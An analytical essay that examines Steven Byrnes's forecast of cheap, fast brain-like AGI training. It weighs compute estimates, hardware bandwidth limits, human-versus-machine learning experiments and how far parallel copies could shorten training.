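Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) uses Carlsmith's estimate to calculate the total computation needed for training. It assumes that a person takes a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for that long performs 10²⁴ FLOP, which Cotra calls the lifetime anchor. With Byrnes's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the total is 10²³ FLOP.

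Developers passed both totals years ago. DeepMind's AlphaStar used about 10²³ FLOP to learn the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Leading models have used more than 10²⁵ since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, as RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10²⁷, according to New York Times figures cited in Parekh's *AI* (2026). That is about 1,000 human lifetimes of computation by Carlsmith's central figure, or 10,000 by Byrnes's.

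An RTX 4090 gaming chip running at full speed for a month performs about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/500 of Byrnes's upper bound of 10²³. The forecast of training on one chip in a few weeks therefore holds only if the real requirement is hundreds of times below that bound. Otherwise, the small group would need a few hundred chips.

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, which she associates with a rise in world economic growth from about 3 to about 30 per cent a year. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5 per cent of the weight in her forecast, and she multiplied its estimate by 1,000, which raises the median to 10²⁷ FLOP.

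She chose the 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily", but she had reasons for a large number. AI systems had needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Manufacturing a technology also tends to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy as producing its natural counterpart. Finally, babies may be born with useful expectations, for example about faces or how objects move, which a machine would have to acquire some other way.

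She gave the anchor low weight largely for economic reasons. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train. If transformative AI took only a little more computation to train, some rich company would probably have built it already, or at least have made a lot of money along the way.

Byrnes replied in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) that the economic argument doesn't apply to an algorithm nobody has discovered, because companies can't spend money on running it. He is right, so Cotra's 5 per cent is not an estimate of how likely his scenario is. She asked what the methods of 2020 could do and set aside the possibility of a breakthrough.

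He also argues that the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. A brain uses about 20 watts, while 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on the chips he had in mind would take about 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much. Translating neurons into FLOP therefore already accounts for silicon's disadvantage. Multiplying by another 1,000 because human artefacts are generally worse than natural ones would raise the power to 200 megawatts. He thinks the true factor is well below 1, at least after a few years of work on efficiency, because programmers would run the algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons.

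The reply is convincing about the comparison with manufacturing but less so about data. Byrnes says that a brain-like algorithm would learn from as little experience as a brain does. But if evolution has partly trained the cortex in advance, the algorithm would need more experience than that, and some of the factor of 1,000 would have to stay.

The extreme version of that argument counts the computation of evolution itself. Cotra estimates that all animal nervous systems, from the first neurons to modern humans, performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP, or 10¹⁴ times as much as training GPT-6 Astra took. She thinks developers could very likely get by with less. The genome can't pass on finished connections, but evolution could have used that computation to find good settings for the learning algorithm, and engineers would then need those settings too.

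Byrnes estimates that raising a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of that engineer's work. The AI researcher Holden Karnofsky's equivalent figure for LLM-style AI is several hundred million times. One explanation is that the brain has far more capacity than a lifetime can fill, and that ideal training would take millions of years. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap. If it does, developers could keep improving a brain-like system for a long time by training it longer.

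### Sparse connections and moving data

Graphics chips reach their advertised speed only on dense arithmetic, which means multiplying large grids of numbers with few zeros. The cortex is sparse, since each neuron connects to a small fraction of its neighbours and most neurons are silent at any given moment.

A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 post accepted the figure of 10¹⁴ spikes per second but argued that a chip built for dense computation would also have to process missing connections as zeros and update everything about 100 times a second. That raises the requirement to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 1,000 times Byrnes's bound. A program could skip the zeros, but it would then have to fetch each connection strength from memory as needed, which takes about 10¹⁴ bytes per second. An RTX 4090 can fetch 10¹², so the objection raises the requirement from one card to between 100 and 1,000. Jacob Cannell, whose criticism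 of a draft led Byrnes to lower his probabilities slightly, also estimated about 1,000 chips for training, mainly because of memory.

Byrnes replied by comparing GPT-3 with the parts of the cortex that handle language and general knowledge. By his estimate, one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, while a tenth of the cortex uses 3 × 10¹² FLOP in the 0.3 seconds it takes to think a thought. If the two accomplish about as much, the dense network does ten times as much per FLOP, so the brain's enormous number of synapses can't be greatly reducing the arithmetic it needs. The commenter used slightly different figures and found the two roughly equal. Both results assume, without a measurement to support it, that one pass through GPT-3 is equivalent to one human thought.

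The commenter's account of LLMs weakens the objection. On that account, an LLM computes much the same thing as the brain's language areas, but with a smaller and denser network. If so, engineers have already found a version of one part of the cortex that suits their chips. But the LLM needed something like 100 times more training data than a person, or even more. A brain-like system might have to be large and sparse to learn as quickly as a person, and then the higher hardware figures would apply.

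Data must also travel between chips. The research project AI Impacts compared brains and supercomputers by traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a machine can follow links through a large random network. If each spike through a synapse counts as one link, the brain's rate is between 2 × 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Leading supercomputers have around 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, so one that matched the brain's TEPS would run at 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is 10 to 300 times Carlsmith's central figure.

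Byrnes thinks this comparison is unfair to computers. The links in the TEPS test lead to random places, so on a big machine nearly all of them cross from one chip to another, while most connections in the brain are short. He estimated that if 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain 13.5 millimetres across, the traffic between them would be about 1,000 times below the headline figure. He is not an expert on parallel computing, and his two ways of counting the fibres that cross a boundary disagreed by a factor of 17. Even with the higher count, the traffic would be more than 100 times below the headline figure. This answers most of the TEPS objection, but not the sparsity objection, which concerns traffic between each chip and its own memory.

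Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that newer chips can improve at running AI models by much more than their gains in FLOP/s suggest. Byrnes's critics calculated the number of cards needed using a 2023 chip, so that number will probably fall faster with newer chips than a comparison of FLOP/s implies.

### The first version and what it would cost

The first version would probably be much less efficient than these estimates assume. Byrnes's 75 per cent figure applies about three years after it becomes widely known how to build such a system. If he is wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some principle the brain uses to save computation and make up for it with brute force.

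Nobody knows how quickly developers would remove that inefficiency. OpenAI found that better algorithms improved efficiency 44-fold over seven years in one area of deep learning, and at that rate a 1,000-fold improvement would take about 13 years. A new method would probably improve faster at first. In 2021 Byrnes guessed that going from rough research code to polished, widely used tools for a new kind of algorithm would take three to six years. His later forecast of two years at most therefore holds only if the first version is already fairly efficient, or if its developers have enough computing power to run it despite the inefficiency.

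A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps one human lifetime of brain computation, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost around $30,000 within five years. The table applies the 2025 price to the estimates above.

| Assumption | Training total (FLOP) | Cost at the 2025 price |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime at Byrnes's upper bound | 10²³ | $67,000 |
| One lifetime at Carlsmith's central figure | 10²⁴ | $670,000 |
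| One lifetime of a sparse brain on dense chips | 10²⁶ | $67 million |
| Cotra's anchor, including the factor of 1,000 | 10²⁷ | $670 million |
| A sparse brain on dense chips, with a further factor of 1,000 for a clumsy first version | 10²⁹ | $67 billion |

A university laboratory could pay for the first two rows, and a well-funded start-up could pay for the third. The fourth would be too expensive for small groups, but the largest AI companies already do training runs of that size. No training run so far has been as large as the last row. That row probably overstates the computing power needed, because a clumsy first version and a poor fit with the chips are partly the same problem. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, and if that continues they will reach 10²⁹ FLOP in about three years.

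## Learning experiments comparing people and machines

The lowest estimates in that table assume a machine that learns from one human lifetime of experience, and nobody has built one. People have higher sample efficiency than current AI, meaning they need far less data to reach a given level of skill. This advantage supports claim 2 only if it comes from a better learning algorithm rather than from what people already know when they start a new task.

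### The size of the gap

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens (words and pieces of words) by adulthood. Leading LLMs train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as many. Patel also writes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 times as much data as the teenager, even if the 16 years before those lessons count as training data.

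Counting words leaves out what people see, hear and touch. Patel puts all of that at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would shrink the gap to roughly a thousandfold. An estimate based on the signals leaving the retina is much higher, at about 15 times the information in a training set of 40 trillion tokens by age 12. But people who are blind from birth get no visual data and are about as intelligent as everyone else, as both Patel and Byrnes point out. Deaf people who sign and read also learn well, though they take in far fewer than 200 million words. The amount of sensory data therefore can't explain why people learn so efficiently.

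Another possible explanation is size, because larger networks need less data. Patel puts leading models at around 5 trillion parameters (weights), about a twentieth of the brain's number of synapses. He tests the idea with a formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

error = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

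No model's error can fall below E, and the other two terms are the error added by having too few parameters and too little data. In the study's fit, a is 0.34 and b is 0.28. When developers split their computing budget between parameters and data in the best way, the parameter term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large network would have no parameter term, so the data term could grow 1.82-fold without raising the error. The network would then need about 8.5 times less data (1.82 to the power 1/0.28). Patel rounds this to 10 and concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

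The arithmetic is right, but the formula describes how well a model predicts the next word, and people are bad at that. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to do better. People learn something other than accurate next-word prediction from their 200 million words, so it is unclear where they belong on this curve, if anywhere. The formula also describes networks trained in the usual way, and networks trained differently might follow a different one.

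Patel's best argument is that LLMs still learn new skills inefficiently after their general training. If the trillions of tokens in that training only make up for what evolution gave people, an LLM should then learn its next skill with little practice. Instead, developers hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, and the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each practice task, where a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Developers do this partly for commercial reasons, because a company can spread the cost of training over billions of uses and has little reason to economise.

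### Familiar things in disguise

Critics think these comparisons match an experienced learner against a beginner. On this view, a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice are a short final round of training, or fine-tuning, after nearly two decades of pretraining on how objects move and what other people are likely to do. A network that starts from random weights has to learn all of that as well as driving.

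If so, people should become much slower when their earlier knowledge stops helping. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested this with a simple platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a hostile pink creature. They changed how the game looked or responded, but kept its structure and the shortest route to the door. A separate group of 120 people played each version, and nobody told them the goal.

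| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Screen turned sideways, or arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as a ladder drawn as fire | 6.1 |
| As with the filled space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
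| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 |
| All clues about objects hidden at once | 20 |

In the last version, players wandered almost at random and died 40 times on average, compared with about three times in the original. Many said they could finish only by memorising the route. Others quit, so the 20-minute figure probably understates the difficulty.

The researchers also checked that the disguises hadn't simply made the game harder to see. They ran a program that learns by trial and error, with built-in curiosity, on a smaller game with similar disguises. Most of the disguises made no difference to the program, but it took about twice as long when similar things stopped looking alike, probably because its type of network is designed on the assumption that they do.

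Knowledge doesn't account for the whole gap, though. The program needed about 4 million inputs to finish the small game, and people needed about 3,000, some 1,300 times fewer. At the same pace, 20 minutes in the fully disguised game comes to about 60,000 inputs, still more than 60 times fewer than the program used on the small game, which was easier. Some of the remaining advantage also comes from knowledge, because the players still knew that things fall down and that the left key moves left. When the researchers made another version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, they could barely finish it themselves, despite having played the earlier one hundreds of times.

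### A learner with built-in knowledge

The opposite experiment gives a machine the knowledge that people start with. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built a program called EMPA that begins with notions of objects, physics, agents and goals. It assumes that objects of one kind behave alike and affect each other only on contact, and that a player wins or loses when the number of some kind of object reaches zero. It still has to learn which rules apply in a particular game.

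EMPA treats each possible set of rules as a hypothesis and rates it by how well it explains what has happened so far. With 10 kinds of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ hypotheses, but the answers to about 125 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would single one out. EMPA gets its answers by steering towards collisions it has not yet seen. It then plans by simulating what would happen under its best hypothesis.

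The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games in the style of Atari's. They drew every object as a coloured block so that nobody could guess its role from its appearance. They measured efficiency as the share of levels completed multiplied by the levels completed per action. EMPA came within a factor of 10 of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games and beat people on about two-thirds. DDQN, a successor to DeepMind's Atari-playing program, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. People usually finished within 1,000 actions, when DDQN was still moving at random.

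Taken with the disguised games, this suggests that the gap between people and machines may have little to do with the learning algorithm, which would count against claim 2. People lose most of their speed without their prior knowledge, and a machine with similar knowledge gains that speed using a method of inference that statisticians have known for centuries.

EMPA receives a list of objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to interpret images. It also chooses among rules written in the same description language that the games' designers used, which gives it an advantage. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work if the language matched the games less closely. Replacing EMPA's deliberate exploration with random moves made it fail about as often as DDQN, so how it explores matters as much as what it knows. People also wrote its knowledge by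 hand. Infants have some notion of objects by the age of two months, and nobody knows how much of it they inherit. If the cortex learns such notions from a few weeks of looking, the algorithm it uses to do so is the one Byrnes thinks is missing.

### Puzzle benchmarks and child-sized text

The ARC-AGI puzzles test how quickly current AI picks up unfamiliar rules. The AI researcher François Chollet designed them to need very little prior knowledge. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small interactive games with no instructions.

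LLMs did terribly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 per cent. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 per cent, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. ARC Prize recorded 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 in November. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way.

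The score depends on memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent when the software around it preserved its private reasoning from one move to the next, but 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The first setup is the fairer comparison with people, who also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of an earlier model's low score to the loss of its reasoning between moves.

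So an LLM that starts with enough knowledge can learn a new game from about as little experience as a person. This removes one reason to think that deep learning can't be sample-efficient, though only for small games with fixed rules and clear endings. The LLM still needed trillions of tokens to get that knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's report on its 2025 contest, also found that the reasoning of leading models was still limited by what their training had covered.

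Networks that learn from the puzzles alone do much worse. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small transformer that starts from random weights and trains for an hour and a half on one gaming card, using only about 1,000 puzzles. It solves 44 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which won an award from ARC Prize, trains on one puzzle at a time and solves 20 to 34 per cent of ARC-AGI-1. These results are remarkable for so little data. People find the puzzles easy, but they can also draw on everything else they know.

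For language, the nearest equivalent is BabyLM, a contest whose entrants train models on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. Some entrants ordered the text from simple to difficult, but this helped little. This counts against the idea that children learn efficiently because adults arrange their lessons well.

### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes concedes that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 20 or 30 hours of driving practice with Waymo's data, and says his argument never relied on that comparison. He argues that no known algorithm could do what the teenager does, even with the same history. Nobody can take a general learning program, let it explore virtual worlds, watch videos and read books for the equivalent of 18 years, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. If such a program existed, he says, somebody would have used it, because that would be far easier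 than what Waymo and Tesla do.

One critic replies that self-driving cars may be held back by their on-board computers. Tesla's current one has 16 gigabytes of memory, which holds at most about 32 billion weights, thousands of times fewer than the brain has synapses. The critic gives a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving experience. Nobody has tried this, and two years is much longer than the 30 hours a person takes to learn.

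The program EfficientZero V2 learns a model of its game, practises inside that model and relearns from stored experience. After two hours of play per game, its median score across 26 Atari games was about 1.3 times the human baseline. It did very badly at games that reward long searches, scoring about 100 points in *Private Eye*, compared with about 70,000 for people.

Byrnes doesn't count data efficiency gained through imagined practice. When people replay a memory or mentally rehearse a chess game, they stop attending to the world, so the practice uses up part of their lifetime's experience. By the same standard, a program that plays for two hours and then practises in imagination for the equivalent of years has had years of practice. That seems right for comparing algorithms, though an engineer who is short of data but not of chips would still benefit. It also weakens Byrnes's argument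 elsewhere. If developers can save data only by computing more, they would close the gap without a new algorithm, but on far more hardware than claim 3 allows.

He accepts as coherent a rival account in which the brain is something like an LLM with 100 trillion weights, and its size explains both its efficiency and why AGI hasn't arrived. He rejects this account mainly on neuroscientific grounds, such as that people keep learning throughout life and that the cortex's circuits look nothing like a transformer's layers.

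### Gwern's proposal

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on AI, combines the idea of size with a different way of training. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, he argues that today's networks settle on the nearest solution that fits the data, which is mostly memorised facts and shortcuts, and never reach the simpler rules that would carry over to new cases.

Gwern starts from an effect called grokking. A small network learning arithmetic first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. If training continues long after that, the network sometimes switches to a method that also works on new examples. He wants to trigger this switch in networks of 10 trillion to 100 trillion parameters, trained on text with about as many words as a child hears. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, would repeatedly jump to a high value and fall again. Each jump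 would push the network out of its current solution, and the fall would let it settle into a better one.

If people learn by repeatedly abandoning memorised solutions, that would explain why they forget most of what they read and why children develop in spurts, with new kinds of mistake just before a new ability. Gwern thinks the alternative, that neurons use some superior architecture or learning rule, has become hard to believe. He says none of the learning rules proposed for neurons does better than backpropagation, but that may only be because nobody has found the brain's rule yet.

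The proposal is speculative, and nobody has trained a network that large in this way. Gwern suggests starting with arithmetic. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1 per cent of problems and check whether the new method improves faster on those as training increases, even if it does worse on ordinary problems.

If he is right, no exotic algorithm is missing, but much of the forecast would still hold. His networks would look like failures until late in training and then improve at many things together, and other developers would probably have dismissed the approach. The small group with a few chips would have more trouble, since a gaming card could hold only a tiny fraction of 100 trillion parameters. Many of the training steps would also have to run in order, so extra chips would do little to speed up training.

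### Separating a better algorithm from better starting knowledge

The results from the disguised games, EMPA and GPT-6 Astra all support the view that people learn new tasks quickly because of the knowledge they start with. The best evidence for a missing algorithm is that people acquire this knowledge from little experience, since the genome can probably supply little of it.

To separate the two, researchers would have to give a network only what a child gets: a few hundred million words, video from a child's point of view, and the freedom to choose what to look at and try. They would then teach the network and a group of teenagers something new to both, disguised as thoroughly as in the experiment by Dubey and colleagues. If the network kept up, no algorithm would be missing. If it fell behind, it might only be too small, so they would have to repeat the test with larger networks and with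 training like Gwern's. A gap that stayed the same as the networks grew would be good evidence for claim 2.

The comparison is easier to make with animals, because an experimenter can control everything a newborn sees. Researchers have raised chicks in virtual reality and compared their vision with that of a transformer. But chicks have no six-layered cortex, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with newborn mammals to learn about the cortical algorithm.

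## How long a brain-like agent would have to learn

A machine that learned as efficiently as a child would still need the experience that a person takes 15 to 30 years to gather. Claim 4 in Byrnes's forecast is that a brain-like system could get through the equivalent in weeks. It could take longer if chips are too slow, if later learning depends so heavily on earlier learning that extra chips don't help, or if some of the experience is available only at the pace of ordinary life.

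### Thirty years in two weeks

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects training from random weights to adult level to take "maybe a couple weeks". Fitting 30 years of learning into two weeks would require a speed-up of about 780-fold. In a footnote, he assumes only "100+-fold", including the gains from faster computation, learning from many experiences at once, and not wasting time as people do. At exactly 100-fold, 30 years of learning would take about 110 days.

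Some of the difference depends on what counts as growing up. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes argued that 30 years is far more than necessary, because the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults and haven't spent all their time learning. Fitting 15 years of learning into two weeks would take a 390-fold speed-up. A machine that never slept would need a third less, or 260-fold, but the brain seems to use sleep to sort and strengthen memories, and a machine might have to do that work too. Even 260 is 2.6 times the 100-fold speed-up Byrnes allows for, and the difference would have to come from faster chips or more parallel learning.

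Missing the target by a factor of eight would hardly matter, since learning would then take 110 days, which is still within his two-year limit. It is less clear that even a 100-fold speedup is realistic.

### The speed of the chips

Byrnes expects training to take 1,000 times less computation than LLMs were using in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his figure is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of his upper bound for one human lifetime. He says this might take "many months" on a single gaming card, but researchers would more likely use something like ten H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips from 2022.

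The time depends on precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Chips calculate faster with fewer bits, but less exactly. The table uses Nvidia's peak speeds for the RTX 4090 and the H100. Nvidia's headline low-precision speeds for the H100 apply only when the chip can skip many zeros, and are otherwise halved, according to *H100*, the University of Tübingen's guide for users of its computing cluster. The table uses the halved speeds.

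| Hardware and precision | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Time for 2 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090, 32-bit | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 7.7 years |
| One RTX 4090, 16-bit | 1.7 to 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.9 to 3.8 years |
| One RTX 4090, 8-bit | 6.6 × 10¹⁴ | 11.5 months |
| Ten H100s, 32-bit, general-purpose units | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ | 11 months |
| Ten H100s, 16-bit | 9.9 × 10¹⁵ | 23 days |
| Ten H100s, 8-bit | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 12 days |

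The estimate of "many months" on a gaming card is therefore right only at 8-bit precision. Developers already train some LLMs largely in 8 bits, and synapses are noisy enough that a brain-like algorithm might not need more. Ten H100s fit his "couple weeks" fairly well. But the 16-bit and 8-bit speeds apply only to dense arithmetic, and real training runs often reach less than half of peak speed.

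Memory bandwidth could be a much tighter limit. If a program had to fetch a connection strength for every spike, as critics of Byrnes's hardware estimate argued, it would fetch 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ bytes for each second of human thought. An H100 can fetch 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, so ten of them would run at between one-third and three times human speed. Thirty years of experience would take them 9 to 90 years. Finishing in two weeks would take a data centre with 2,300 to 23,000 chips.

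Byrnes gives two reasons to think a brain-like agent could learn much faster than a human. The first is that the cortex stores at most 100 gigabytes of useful knowledge, which ten H100s could read in full more than 300 times a second. The second is that chips switch about 10 million times faster than neurons fire, so even if engineers were 100,000 times worse than the brain at parallelizing the work, they could still run the agent at 100 times human speed. The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses work in parallel and a chip has to process them in turn.

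Engineers can also get around the memory limit by having many copies with the same connection strengths learn at once, so that a chip can fetch each strength once and use it for all of them. LLM developers depend on this. It would save less in a sparse network, where each copy uses different connections at any moment. It is also useful for training only if developers can combine what the copies learn.

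### The AlphaStar comparison

In 2021 Byrnes estimated how long a brain-like agent would take to train by scaling up from AlphaStar, which he took to have used 10²³ FLOP over 14 days. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a human brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime, so the same set-up would need 140 days, about 80 times human speed.

The 14 days and the 10²³ FLOP may come from different versions of the program. The 14 days are for the version in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which beat two professional players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes a later version that outranked 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. Its 12 agents each trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's AI chips. Spread over that run, 10²³ FLOP comes to about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per chip, a plausible rate. If the total is for the later version, the scaling gives 440 days, or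 25 times human speed. The Register (2019) calculated that renting the chips for the 44 days would have cost $3.2 million at list price.

Both figures show only how quickly DeepMind could run the computation. Each agent in the 14-day run played up to 200 years of StarCraft, about 5,200 times faster than real time, by playing thousands of games at once. No single game had to run much faster than a person plays. AlphaZero trained in a similar way. Of the 5,064 chips Epoch AI lists for it, 5,000 played games and 64 updated the network. If a brain-like learner could not pool experience from parallel runs, these training times would be weak evidence of how quickly it could learn.

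AlphaStar also began by imitating human players, a head start that Byrnes doesn't want to give a brain-like system. Vinyals and colleagues tested how much this mattered in a simplified version of the training. With full use of human data, the program reached a playing-strength rating of 1,540. Without any, it reached 149 after billions of steps of parallel play, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. A better algorithm might explore more cleverly, as people do, but AlphaStar's training time can't simply be applied to a learner that has no examples to imitate.

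### Ten copies of an eight-year-old

Commenters on Byrnes's 2021 post asked about parallel experience, and he turned the question into a puzzle. Developers make ten copies of a model equivalent to an eight-year-old's brain. For the next hour, one copy reads a book about trucks, another watches a baking programme, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. Can the developers then combine everything the copies learned into one model that is no worse than if it had done all ten things in sequence?

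Copies of a brain-like agent might shorten its training by studying different subjects in parallel and merging what they learned. Byrnes guessed that a machine learning engineer would expect this to work, because the field does it all the time, and that a biologist would not, because brains never evolved to do it. His own view was in between. People have to learn multiplication before exponentiation, but they could learn about trucks and baking in either order. He was "cautiously optimistic" that training could be shortened somewhat if the copies merged often and studied different enough subjects, though he didn't know by how much.

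The commenter who had raised the issue thought the biologist's argument was circular. Animals can't split and merge, so evolution would never have selected for an algorithm that allowed it, and its absence in animals isn't evidence of whether the algorithm would permit it. The commenter also argued that each experience gives a learner only a noisy estimate of how its connections should change, and that averaging many experiences gives a better one. In one experiment on image recognition, a network that averaged over its entire training set before each change needed 3,000 sequential changes, while the usual method needed 117,000. However, the network that averaged had to go through the data about ten times as often.

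The brain may gain less than artificial networks do from averaging over many experiences. It learns from one experience at a time, and another commenter observed that nobody knows how it handles the noise. A learner that already extracts most of the information in each experience has less noise left to average away, so the efficiency that makes the cortical algorithm attractive could also make it harder to speed up with more chips.

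The arithmetic also shows how much depends on the part that has to come in order. Suppose a share *s* of the experience must come in sequence and *N* copies can divide up the rest. Then

training time = (years of experience ÷ speed of each copy) × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

The table applies this to 30 years of experience and 100 copies.

| Speed of each copy, relative to a person | All of it in order | 10 per cent in order | 1 per cent in order |
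|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 30 years | 3.3 years | 7 months |
| 10 times | 3 years | 4 months | 22 days |
| 100 times | 110 days | 12 days | 2 days |

Adding copies soon stops speeding up training. If a tenth of childhood learning has to happen in order, even unlimited copies can't make training more than ten times faster. Byrnes's two-week figure is plausible if each copy also runs 100 times faster than a person. If each copy runs only at human speed, two weeks is possible only if almost nothing in a childhood depends on what came before it.

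### Merging and forgetting

In ordinary large training runs, copies of a network process different data, average their proposed changes after every step, and all apply the result. The copies stay identical, so they never need to be merged. Byrnes's puzzle is harder because the copies learn separately for an hour.

Researchers have tried this with artificial networks. In 2016 a Google team found that averaging the weights of two networks produced a useless network if they had started from different random weights, but worked surprisingly well if they had started from the same ones. DeepMind researchers later let copies of a language model train separately for hundreds of steps between merges, and the resulting model was about as good as one trained in the ordinary way, even when each copy trained on different kinds of text. The ten eight-year-olds also share a starting point, so these results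 are encouraging. But the copies in these experiments were learning one skill, predicting text or recognising images, and hundreds of steps is a small part of a training run.

Merging has to preserve old knowledge as well as add new. A network trained only on new material tends to overwrite what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. LLM developers mostly avoid this by shuffling their data, so that every subject keeps coming up. AlphaStar's training had a similar problem. Agents that played only against their current selves forgot how to beat earlier strategies, and their worst win rate against any past version averaged 46 per cent. Adding past versions as opponents raised that figure to 71 per cent, while overall playing strength barely changed.

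Forgetting was still a problem in 2025, when a group at MIT had a language model rewrite new passages as study material and then train on it. The model learned the new facts, but it recalled earlier passages less well as the updates accumulated. Leading LLMs avoid this by storing what they learn on the job outside their weights, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Ten copies that learn this way can pool their notes, but this is much like ten colleagues talking to each other. Byrnes expects such sharing to save little time, because a young AI can already read all of humanity's textbooks.

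People forget things, but learning to drive doesn't make anyone lose the ability to speak. The cortex evidently has some way of learning things in sequence that standard networks lack, which is better evidence for claim 2 than most results of the learning experiments. This way of learning may make copies of an agent harder to merge. For instance, if the cortex protects old knowledge by making well-used connections harder to change, ten copies would gradually harden different connections, and averaging the copies would degrade what each had learned.

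A learner could also merge experience without merging weights, by studying recordings of what its copies saw. AlphaStar's agents learned partly from games that earlier versions of themselves had played, though the designers needed three techniques to correct for differences between how the earlier versions and the current agent played. Learning from recordings saves time when experience is slow to collect, but it saves less when the learning itself is slow, because one learner still has to work through the recordings from ten copies.

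### Sensitive periods

Childhood gives some idea of how much learning has to happen in order. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of kittens about a month old for a few days. Most neurons in the visual cortex stopped responding to that eye, while closing an adult cat's eye for far longer had little effect. The sensitive period for language is longer and less strict. Deaf people who first encounter a sign language after childhood rarely master its grammar as well as those who grew up with it.

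None of this shows that early learning has to be slow. A kitten's critical period for vision lasts weeks, and a machine could have good input from the start. The end of the critical period is also partly controlled by biological mechanisms separate from learning. When researchers dissolved some of the molecular mesh around neurons in the visual cortex of adult rats, closing an eye changed the cortex again, as it does in young animals. An engineer could presumably change the equivalent setting in a program.

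Artificial networks have no such mesh, but they still have something like a sensitive period. A network trained on blurred images for too long at the start never quite catches up with one trained on sharp images throughout. Early learning seems to commit a network to certain ways of representing the world, and later learning builds on them.

That suggests raising a single learner through early childhood and copying it only once its basic representations have settled. The copies would then share a starting point, which merging requires. If the first five years had to happen in order, finishing training in two weeks would still require each copy to run at 130 times human speed, regardless of the number of copies.

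### Experience that runs in real time

Fast chips don't speed up learning when the learner has to wait for its data. Text, video and simulations can be sped up, and people upload more video to YouTube in a day than the roughly 175,000 hours a person is awake in thirty years. But a system can't speed up falling objects or people's replies. To a system thinking 780 times faster than a person, a ten-second wait for a reply would feel like more than two hours.

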